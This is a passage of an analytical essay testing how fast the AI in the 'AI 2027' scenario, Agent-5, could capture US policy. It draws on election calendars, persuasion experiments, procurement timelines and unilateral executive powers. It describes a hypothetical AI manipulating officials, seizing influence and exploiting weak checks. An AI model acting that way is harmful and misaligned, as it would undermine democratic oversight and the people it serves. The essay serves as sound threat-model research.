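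Extending a term requires a constitutional amendment. Two-thirds of each chamber of Congress must normally propose it, and 38 of the 50 states must ratify it. If state legislatures ratify it, at least 75 chambers must vote in favour, and 13 states can block the amendment by doing nothing. The fastest amendment so far, which lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, took 100 days from proposal to ratification. If everyone agreed on the first day, an amendment might take only a week or two, so even the dates when terms end ultimately depend on agreement. But a persuader would have to win thousands of legislators over, in public, to a proposal to keep politicians in power.

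A President can leave early by resigning. The House can impeach a President, but removal requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has never convicted one. The Vice President and a majority of the cabinet can declare a President unable to serve, but if the President disputes this, keeping the President out of power requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Voters cannot recall a President or a member of Congress.

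### Parliamentary systems

In a parliamentary system the head of government has to keep the support of a majority in parliament, and can lose office on almost any day. On 1 June 2018 Spain's parliament voted by 180 to 169 to replace Mariano Rajoy with Pedro Sánchez, a week after Sánchez's party had filed the motion. In Britain, James Callaghan's government lost a confidence vote by 311 to 310 in March 1979, and he had to call an election.

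A British prime minister can also call an early election. Rishi Sunak announced one on 22 May 2024 for 4 July, 43 days later, and the new government took office the day after the vote. The law requires 25 working days between the end of a parliament and polling day, so even a prime minister who follows an AI's every suggestion has to wait about five weeks for the vote.

An AI that advised a prime minister could time an election for when the polls looked good. But it would also have to keep a majority of legislators content every week, since a few rebels might bring the government down. An American President is much safer from removal between elections. Fixed terms therefore help a persuader who has already captured the White House and delay anyone who wants to undo the capture.

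### The scenario's dates on the American calendar

| Date | American calendar | Race ending of *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | 13 months before the general election | The committee votes to keep using Agent-4 |
| December 2027 | – | Probably the last month in which people could have kept control |
| Mid-2028 | Party conventions | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public |
| 7 November 2028 | Voters choose a President, the whole House and about a third of the Senate | Factories are heading for a million new robots a month |
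| 3 and 20 January 2029 | The new Congress sits, then the new President takes office | – |
| 2029 | – | The treaty with China replaces Agent-5 with a joint successor |
| Mid-2030 | A few months before the next midterm elections | The successor kills almost everyone |

Between October 2027 and the end of 2029, Americans hold one federal general election and inaugurate one President. The main text of the race ending mentions neither. This gap is smaller than it seems, because the most important part of the capture ends about ten months before the election. A three-month process starting at a random point in the two-year federal election cycle would have about a one in eight chance of including a general election.

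Agent-5 also does not need voters' permission for what it does in those months. In November 2027 most Americans favour negotiating with China, but the President sides with OpenBrain's leaders and the race continues. The officials Agent-5 advises already have the power to sign contracts, issue orders and deploy the AI in the armed forces. They keep that power until their terms end, so a defeated administration has another 74 days after the election.

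An election can still take away much of the influence Agent-5 has gained. The Constitution bars anyone from being elected President more than twice, so President Trump cannot win in 2028. The winner will take office on 20 January 2029 and fill about 4,000 political posts. If the scenario's treaty comes after that date, Agent-5 needs the agreement of a President who may have campaigned against it. However, most generals and career officials will stay, and the candidates may already rely on Agent-5's advice.

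The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes the 2028 presidential campaign. In March 2028 OpenBrain's net approval rating is around −20%, and the Vice President campaigns on having stopped the company from building a dangerous superintelligence. The committee that controls Safer-3, then OpenBrain's best model, argues over who may use it as a campaign adviser and gives both parties the same access. In the race ending, if Agent-5 advised both candidates, voters could replace the President without removing the AI from the White House.

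In the race ending, the public has also become much happier by mid-2028. People are losing their jobs, but the economy is booming and politicians with AI advisers compensate them generously. Agent-5 would then win votes mainly through results, which most voters notice without discussing politics with a chatbot. That requires the compensation to reach people before November. If it didn't, the public could be angry about job losses, as it is in early 2028 in the slowdown ending.

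### What AI can do in a conversation

The best evidence on persuasion by argument comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments, run in Britain between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AI out-persuaded human experts. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

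The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with the control group, and how many more points the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
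| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had voted on which policies to argue about and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI and could look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No human persuader beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers who had raised money professionally for such causes increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

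Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An AI that briefs a President aloud would lose some of this advantage, because it could speak no faster than the President could follow. Agent-5 might compensate by judging better what to say, but these experiments used much weaker models and so could not test this.

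In September 2026 the researchers asked the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who answered about policy, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

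If an AI talked to voters once in the spring of 2028, most of the effect would therefore be gone by November. Agent-5 could talk to them every day until the election, but nobody knows whether repeated conversations would strengthen the original effect or only maintain it.

### Reaching voters who have not agreed to listen

People in these experiments had signed up to talk and were paid for it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching them, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would not transform an election.

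Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally.
- The second used an ordinary chatbot.
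- The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or about 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open debate.

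One point could still matter in a close election. If one voter in a hundred switches from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by two points. That would have reversed the 2024 results in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and therefore the result of the presidential election. But votes are probably harder to change than opinions on an economic policy, because many people are loyal to a party. Not everyone would use the same chatbot, either.

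Campaigns had tried AI on real voters by the 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied to its chatbot, and 10 to 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters contacted, that is 170 to 340 people. Even if the 21-point effect applied to their votes, the campaign would gain 36 to 71 votes.

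Tadepalli also notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet they lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence, because the AI was used to make advertisements rather than to talk with voters, and many other things affect elections and polls. Conversation does seem to work better than advertising once people take part. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

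### Officials and rival persuaders

None of this research measures how well an AI could persuade a senator or a general. Officials usually know more about their subject than survey participants do, and they are accountable for their decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. They also note that the human persuaders were strangers to the listener, and that the AI's advantage may not extend to people the listener knows and trusts. Most senior officials have advisers they know and trust.

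Getting attention is the main obstacle to persuading voters, but it would hardly hinder Agent-5 in government, because officials already choose to consult it. An official can also do what the AI wants the next morning, by signing a contract, whereas a voter has to stay persuaded for ten months, until polling day.

The experiments also gave each participant only one side of the argument, whereas in an election the other candidate can reply. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. A rival AI might likewise undo much of Agent-5's effect on public opinion if people listened to both.

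The race ending has no such rival on the American side, and China's AI makes a deal with Agent-5. Competition would be more likely in AI Futures Project's later variant, where the race is closer. Giving both parties the same AI may not help. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even with equal access, a supplier could favor one side by choosing which positions its model will argue for.

### The votes of November 2026

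The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 let American voters express their views on AI, among many other issues. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

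Opposition was clearer where people voted on data centers directly. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data center construction, and voters sided against the industry on nearly all of them. The news organisation Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. It also reported that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

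These votes are a problem for an AI that needs many new buildings. It would have to persuade people in dozens of towns who object to burdens they expect to bear themselves. But a November vote may come too late to stop a project that began in the spring, and developers can look for sites elsewhere. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* might also bypass local rules, if federal or state law allowed it.

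The new Congress does not sit until 3 January 2027, 61 days after the election. Until then the outgoing members, including those who lost their seats, keep all their powers. That gap alone is about two-thirds as long as the scenario's three-month capture. President Trump was not on the ballot, so voters who want a different President will have to wait until November 2028 to elect one and until January 2029 for the winner to take office.

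## Staff, procurement, software and construction after a decision is made

How long a decision takes to carry out depends on the government's implementation capacity, which is the staff, money, systems and skills it has for the job. A superhuman persuader can talk officials into giving its favoured project more staff and money, but that leaves less for other projects. The hangar in Pressman and Wildavsky's study would have taken time to build even if all 70 agreements had been reached on the first day.

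### Good evidence that cities did not use

An adviser who relies on good arguments needs officials to act on evidence they already accept. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) measured how often officials do this by following up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a small change to how a city wrote to people, such as plainer wording on a demand for an unpaid traffic fine. On average, the changes raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%.

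The cities adopted the tested change after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%), although conditions favoured adoption. The changes cost little, city staff had helped to design them, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. Some staff still remembered the results years later, and 14 of the 15 recollections were correct.

| Trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| The change had no effect or a negative one | 25% |
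| It had a positive effect that could have been chance | 25% |
| It had a positive, statistically significant effect | 30% |
| It altered a message the city already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |
| It was part of a new message | 12% (6 of 52) |

Before the results came out, 118 people, mostly researchers or staff of similar consultancies, predicted them. They guessed the overall adoption rate well, at 32%. But they expected adoption to be only 11 percentage points higher for existing messages, and the government workers among them expected 22 points, while the actual gap was 55.

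Changing the wording of an existing letter is easy because the letter already has a budget and somebody whose job is to send it. A new letter requires somebody to take on an extra task, and in most of these cases the city stopped sending anything. DellaVigna and colleagues did not choose at random which trials used existing messages, so the two groups may differ in other ways. But the gap was just as large among trials within the same city, and nearly the same for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send.

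The researchers also asked city staff what would help them most to adopt changes that work. Staff ranked priority from their leaders near the top, and stronger evidence and simple reminders at the bottom. A better argument for the new letter would therefore have achieved little. But a persuader with the mayor's attention could get the mayor to make the letter a priority, and a capable AI could send it without adding to anyone's workload. The trials are strong evidence that an adviser who only supplies good reasons would change little, but much weaker evidence that Agent-5 would be similarly limited.

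### Fukuyama's water system

Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, argues that a shortage of intelligence is not what limits economic growth today. He recalls an engineer at a leading AI company suggesting that artificial general intelligence could soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. He replies that people already know what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear losing their jobs to automation, business owners don't want crews digging up the street, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. He writes that a superintelligent machine might understand all this but would have no way to overcome it.

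That conclusion seems too strong. Most of the obstacles on Fukuyama's list are people who have not agreed, and a superhuman persuader would be better than anyone at finding terms they could accept, such as guaranteed jobs for the workers or lower bills for the poorest residents. But the gangs would lose real income, and even if everyone agreed, someone would still have to pay for the pipes and crews would still have to dig up the streets.

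Fukuyama's point about physical products is harder to answer. Designers of new objects try something, watch it fail and change the design. He doubts that any amount of intelligence could simulate the material world well enough to replace this trial and error. A better designer would presumably need fewer attempts, but each attempt would still take time.

### How rules harden on the way down

Jennifer Pahlka, who has worked for years on government technology, argues in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024) that flexible laws become stricter as each layer of a bureaucracy turns them into instructions for the layer below.

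Her main example is a federal information security law. It lets agencies choose from about 300 protective measures, called controls, to suit each system. In practice, engineers often have to put all 300 in place before they can launch anything, which adds months and sometimes years. Several levels of management have to sign off on a shorter list, and if any of them refuses, the team has to go back to the full one. Most of the people signing cannot judge which controls matter. A compliance officer who allows an exception may be blamed if something goes wrong, but is rarely blamed for a late launch.

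Hiring rules can become rigid in the same way. In 2017 Jack Cable beat about 600 other researchers in a contest to find security flaws in Pentagon software, and its organizers encouraged him to apply for a job. The personnel office rejected him because his résumé listed programming tools instead of the general phrases in the job description. It advised him to sell computers at an electronics shop for a few years and then reapply. Cable got the job only after increasingly senior officials intervened. Many government employees wrongly believe the law forbids experts from assessing applicants in their own field.

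Convincing only the head of a department may therefore change little further down. But much of this delay comes from fear of blame, which is easier to remove than a legal requirement. A written assurance from above might persuade a compliance officer to accept 40 well-chosen controls instead of all 300. Agent-5 also has enough copies to talk to staff at every level at once, or to put all 300 controls in place so that nobody has to be persuaded to accept fewer.

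### How quickly organisations take up AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, argues that AI will transform society over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out their four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws change to make good use of them. The later stages are slow, and progress in the earlier stages often depends on what people learn in the later ones.

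In a set of slides, Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more after they rearranged the whole factory around many small motors, which took decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, he and Kapoor write that the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation limits speed. On their website, Normal Tech, they add that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, so institutions have many chances to influence the outcome.

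Some of their evidence is now old. They cited a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, AI got people to give about three times as much of their own money as professional canvassers did. The sums were tiny, and giving to charity may not be against a donor's interests, but the result makes the prediction seem less likely to hold.

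A reply by oliviahelens, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first. It objects that a gradual start would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, and so is poor evidence about what follows. This is a fair criticism of the word "normal", but it does little to weaken the argument about the speed of the early stages.

A more serious problem with applying Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to policy capture is that it describes averages. An economy changes slowly because millions of firms have to reorganise, including the slowest. Agent-5 needs only a few hundred senior officials to ask it for advice, and they can do that without redesigning their departments. Slow diffusion would matter more if Agent-5's plan depended on thousands of local offices changing how they work.

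### Which work an AI could do itself

The work that follows a decision falls into three groups, which an AI could speed up to very different degrees.

| Kind of work | Examples | What an AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, code and cases | Writing guidance, replacing old software, checking benefit claims | Nearly all of it | Trials with real users and data |
| Acts that need an authorised person | Signing a contract, accepting a security risk, appointing staff | The preparation | Reading, judging and signing |
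| Construction | Laying pipes, connecting a building to the grid | Design, scheduling and permit applications | Making, moving and installing things |

Stanford HAI's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes an AI tool that searched 500 million words of state statutes for reporting duties, commissions and fees, faster than any team of lawyers could have read them. It found a lot of clutter. One report took 3,500 staff hours to produce, and California agencies may never have completed 30% of the reports they still owe. But San Francisco still needed legislation to simplify its reporting duties, and New York's governor had to issue an executive order telling agencies to remove outdated requirements.

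### Hiring, contracts and security approval

Acts that need an authorised person can take a few minutes, but the procedures around them often take months.

| Step | How long it takes | Who can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a federal employee | 101 days on average in the 2024 fiscal year | The agency, especially if the personnel office lets it skip the usual competition |
| Inviting bids for a large contract | Usually at least 45 days | The agency, for urgent needs and many commercial products |
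| Deciding a losing bidder's protest | Up to 100 days | The agency can let work continue if it finds the need urgent |
| Approving software for government use | Months, sometimes years | The official who accepts the security risk |

**Hiring.** The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wants to cut the average time to hire a federal employee to 80 days, according to its *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*. MeriTalk traced that figure to an order President Trump signed on his first day back in office. If an agency began hiring on the first day of AI 2027's three-month political capture and took 80 days, the new employee would start work shortly before the capture ended.

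The federal workforce also shrank in 2025, when about 317,000 employees left and about 68,000 joined, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*. An agency that has lost many staff will carry out decisions more slowly if people do the work, but it also has more reason to give the work to an AI and fewer people to check what the AI does.

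**Contracts.** For most purchases above a few hundred thousand dollars, an agency has to announce the purchase 15 days before it invites bids, and then give companies at least 30 days to respond. If a losing bidder protests to GAO, the contract normally waits for the decision, which can take 100 days. These periods could therefore add up to 145 days, even if officials knew from the start which supplier they wanted. When GAO examined 129 contracts for weapons systems in 2018, the time between inviting bids and signing ranged from less than a month to more than four years.

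Agencies have ways to shorten or avoid these periods. They can shorten the notice for commercial products, which would include most AI services, skip open competition if the need is urgent enough, or add work to a contract they have already signed. A supplier that the government already uses, as it uses OpenBrain in the scenario, would seldom have to start the process from the beginning.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

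The US military has tried to make these steps much faster for AI. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, signed on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his staff to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He asked staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", although "alignment" there may mean agreement between offices. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated obstacles such as security approval and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

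This is a nearly ideal test of what happens when the leadership needs no persuading. The department missed its target in the cases that have become public.

Google's Gemini was already on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, when the strategy came out. Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reported that Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached military users about eight weeks after commercial customers. A Google executive presented this as fast, saying they were "only eight weeks behind".

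ChatGPT had to join the platform as a new product, and took much longer. OpenAI announced the plan on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. In June the expected date was early July (Kelley and Konkel 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*). It went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. Tucker (2026) mentions months of security testing in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was still only coming "soon". Other government users had been able to use GPT-5.6 models since early August because OpenAI offered them through a product that already had security approval (Kelley 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*).

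Hegseth had announced Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, in January, but it arrived on the same day as ChatGPT. Vincent (2026) notes in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the department had also planned to add Claude until its dispute with Anthropic.

As in the city trials, an existing channel made a large difference. A new version of an approved product took eight weeks, while a new product took more than six months. Eight weeks would fit within the scenario's three months but would use up most of them. Agent-5 would also come from a company the government already depends on.

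Once a tool was on the platform, staff took it up very quickly. GenAI.mil had 500,000 users within a week of its launch in December 2025 and a million within a month. After six months, CDAO, the department's digital and AI office, counted more than 1.6 million users out of about three million people with access. It said that many tasks that had taken months now took days. One laboratory director cut the time to draft descriptions of contract work from weeks to hours. Staff were under some pressure to use AI, though the department's chief data officer called the growth "organic". Fortune (2026) quotes a memo in which Hegseth told staff that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

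In June 2026 the President tried again to remove the remaining delay. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their procurement so that staff could have models as advanced as the public's. It also directed them to ensure that no company could materially modify an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If OpenBrain wanted to replace Agent-4 with Agent-5 inside a military system, a clause like that would give officials a chance to stop the change, and the length of the delay would depend on how carefully they reviewed it.

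Existing channels would also help keep Agent-5 in place once it was adopted. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. Officials can issue a removal order within a day, but they may hesitate if thousands of people rely on the AI and nobody has prepared a replacement.

### Software rewritten in days and broadband delayed for years

Private companies have moved even faster than the Pentagon on some kinds of work. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to rewrite Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code.

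The Bun rewrite weakens any argument that old government software is a fixed obstacle. The Internal Revenue Service still keeps taxpayers' records on a system that dates from the 1960s, and an AI that can rewrite half a million lines in 11 days could plausibly replace much of it. But the people who rewrote Bun knew what it was supposed to do and could release it when they were satisfied. A tax agency also has to move decades of records, keep refunds arriving, and get several officials to sign off on security.

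As in the hypothetical 400-day process, when an AI does its work faster, the steps it cannot take, such as security approval, make up a larger share of the total time.

Large public programmes combine all these kinds of delay. In November 2021 Congress provided $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it, through a law that had passed the Senate by 69 to 30.

| Date | What happened | Months since the law |
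|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | The President signs the law | 0 |
| May 2022 | The Commerce Department publishes the rules for the grants | 6 |
| June 2023 | It announces each state's share, after another agency has mapped which homes lack broadband | 19 |
| June 2025 | A new administration changes the rules and tells states to invite bids again | 43 |
| November 2025 | The department begins approving the revised plans in large numbers | 48 |

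After four years, the programme had not connected any homes. Companies that win the grants then have up to four more years to build the networks.

The programme was approved at the start, so almost none of this wait was spent getting a majority. An AI could have done much of the mapping, planning and comparison of bids in weeks. States had a year to choose companies and complete their final plans under the old rules, but only 90 days to repeat the bidding under the new ones. Most of them managed it, which suggests that the original timetable was generous. The change of rules in 2025 was a political decision that a persuader might have prevented or brought about sooner. Neither persuasion nor faster office work could have removed the time crews need to dig trenches, hang cables on poles and connect houses.

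### Power and buildings

AI itself depends on construction of this kind. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double the roughly 415 they used in 2024, and named AI as the most important driver of the growth. It estimated that strains on the grid could delay about a fifth of planned data centre projects. It also reported that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years, and that a new transmission line typically takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies.

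Part of the time it takes to build a transmission line goes to permits and landowners' objections, which persuasion and waivers could reduce. But transformers have to be made in factories. A persuader can talk a manufacturer into delivering to one customer first, but another customer then waits longer, just as giving one bill time on the Senate floor delays another. To make more transformers, manufacturers have to build more factories, which need their own machines and trained workers. An AI that was better than any engineer could redesign transformers to use fewer scarce parts, or increase the output of existing factories. Nobody knows how much time this would save, because no such AI exists yet.

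Builders in a hurry can also avoid the longest queues. In 2024 xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Such projects usually take years. xAI moved into an empty factory and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid to supply all its power. Environmental groups objected that the turbines ran without the required air pollution permits, and the county did not approve a permit for 15 of them until July 2025.

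A government that wanted more such projects could waive the permits in advance, as the special economic zones in *AI 2027* do. That would save lawyers and planners a lot of time, but it would not produce more turbines. In Memphis, the chips, turbines and building already existed when the 122 days began.

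## Decisions that few people can take, and decisions that only need to be blocked

Waiting periods and the need for many people's approval slow anyone who tries to change policy by the usual route. A defender of *AI 2027* can reply that Agent-5 has two ways around them. It can ask for decisions that a President or a cabinet secretary can make almost alone, or it can try to keep policy as it is, which only requires other people's proposals to fail.

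### Large decisions with few signatures

| Decision | Who makes it | What they have to show | How long an example took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The President | A power that the Constitution or a statute already gives | 21 days from the first analysis of a leaked draft to signature |
| Change to a contract | An agency's contracting officer | That the change fits the contract's general scope | One day between the break with Anthropic and a contract with OpenAI |
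| Order under the Defense Production Act | The President or a delegated official | A need of national defence | 12 days from order to contract |
| National emergency | The President | Nothing specific, but the President must name the powers to be used | One day to declare, 200 days to move the money |
| Export control letter | The Commerce Department | A risk that the export rules cover | Effective the same day |

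An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch, and needs no vote or comment period. The President signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, had published an analysis of a nearly identical leaked draft on 20 November. But an order cannot repeal a state law or create a power that no statute gives, so this one could only tell federal agencies to use the powers they already had.

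Federal contracts usually let the government order changes within the contract's general scope, or end the contract even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. A new contract needs a willing supplier, but the government can find one quickly. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified Pentagon systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

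The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make companies serve government orders before other customers. It also lets the President use loans, purchases and subsidies to support production needed for national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence before using the priority powers. Purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million to fill one shortage normally need an act of Congress. The President can waive that requirement during a national emergency, or by finding that the shortage would severely impair national defence. President Biden used the waiver in February 2023, and President Trump used it for a series of energy projects in April 2026.

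In March 2020 President Trump ordered the use of the Defense Production Act to make General Motors produce ventilators. The government signed a contract for 30,000 of them 12 days later. The company had begun preparing before the order, but it did not finish delivering them until about the start of September. In October 2026 the administration invoked the act again to increase fuel production, but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that experts doubted it would help much.

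When the President declares a national emergency, more than 100 additional statutory powers become available. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency, and the President can renew a declaration each year without anyone else's consent. On 15 February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border after Congress approved less money for a wall than he wanted. Congress passed a resolution to end the emergency, he vetoed it, and the House failed to override the veto. On 3 September, the Pentagon released $3.6 billion for the wall from military construction projects. The declaration did not need approval from outside the executive branch, but officials still needed more than six months to decide which projects would lose money.

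### Military matters and contracts

Many of these decisions are exempt from the comment periods of ordinary rulemaking, even when the good cause exception does not apply. As GAO explains, the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about military and foreign affairs functions, public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. These rules are also exempt from the act's 30-day delay before a rule takes effect.

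An agency can therefore change how the armed forces use an AI system without asking the public first. Government procurement rules are a partial exception, because a separate law normally requires significant ones to be published 60 days before they take effect. Officials can waive that period if the need is urgent, and individual contracts don't need public comment.

The exemptions remove a waiting period but add no powers. The Pentagon can decide to have an AI plan its supply routes without taking public comment, but it cannot exempt a civilian factory from a safety law just because the factory makes robots for the army.

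### The letter that switched off Fable

The fastest of these decisions so far came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), this included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

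According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Committee members also asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the department had acted on its own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call.

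The department regularly uses private letters of this kind to stop exports of chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's code or its weights (the numbers that make it work).

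All outside scrutiny came after the models went offline:

- Six days after the letter, members of the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the export control statute, according to Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).
- Eleven days after it, a legal technology company sued.
- Kessler answered the committee's questions in July.

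By then the restriction was largely over. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* gives 30 June as the end date, 18 days after the letter. Anthropic's negotiations with the government had settled the matter before Congress or a court could.

The case is strong evidence that a few officials can take a very large decision in a day, but it does not show that such decisions favour an AI. Officials who came to distrust Agent-5 could send OpenBrain the same letter after persuading just as few colleagues.

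### What can stop such a decision, and when

| Limit | When it applies | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | Before | Prevent spending that Congress has not funded |
| Conditions in a statute | Before, but often only the President judges whether the facts meet them | Require a written finding |
| Officials who refuse or resign | Before | Delay the decision until somebody else carries it out |
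| Courts | Usually after | Suspend or cancel the decision |
| Inspectors general | Usually after | Investigate and report |
| A vote in Congress to end an emergency | After | End it, if two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto |

Congress's control of money is the strongest of the limits that apply in advance. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, and the Antideficiency Act makes it a crime for officials to knowingly commit money that Congress has not provided. A President can order a thousand military robots today, but the Pentagon cannot lawfully buy them unless an existing fund covers the purchase. As with the wall, an emergency can widen the choice of funds, but Congress must still have appropriated the money. This limit has much less effect on decisions that cost little, such as giving an AI access to military files, or on privately funded factories.

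Conditions in a statute are weaker than they look, because the official who wants to act often decides whether they are met. If the Defense Production Act requires a shortage, the President decides whether there is one. A court may disagree later, as the Supreme Court did about the emergency tariffs, but courts rarely question a President's judgement about what national defence requires.

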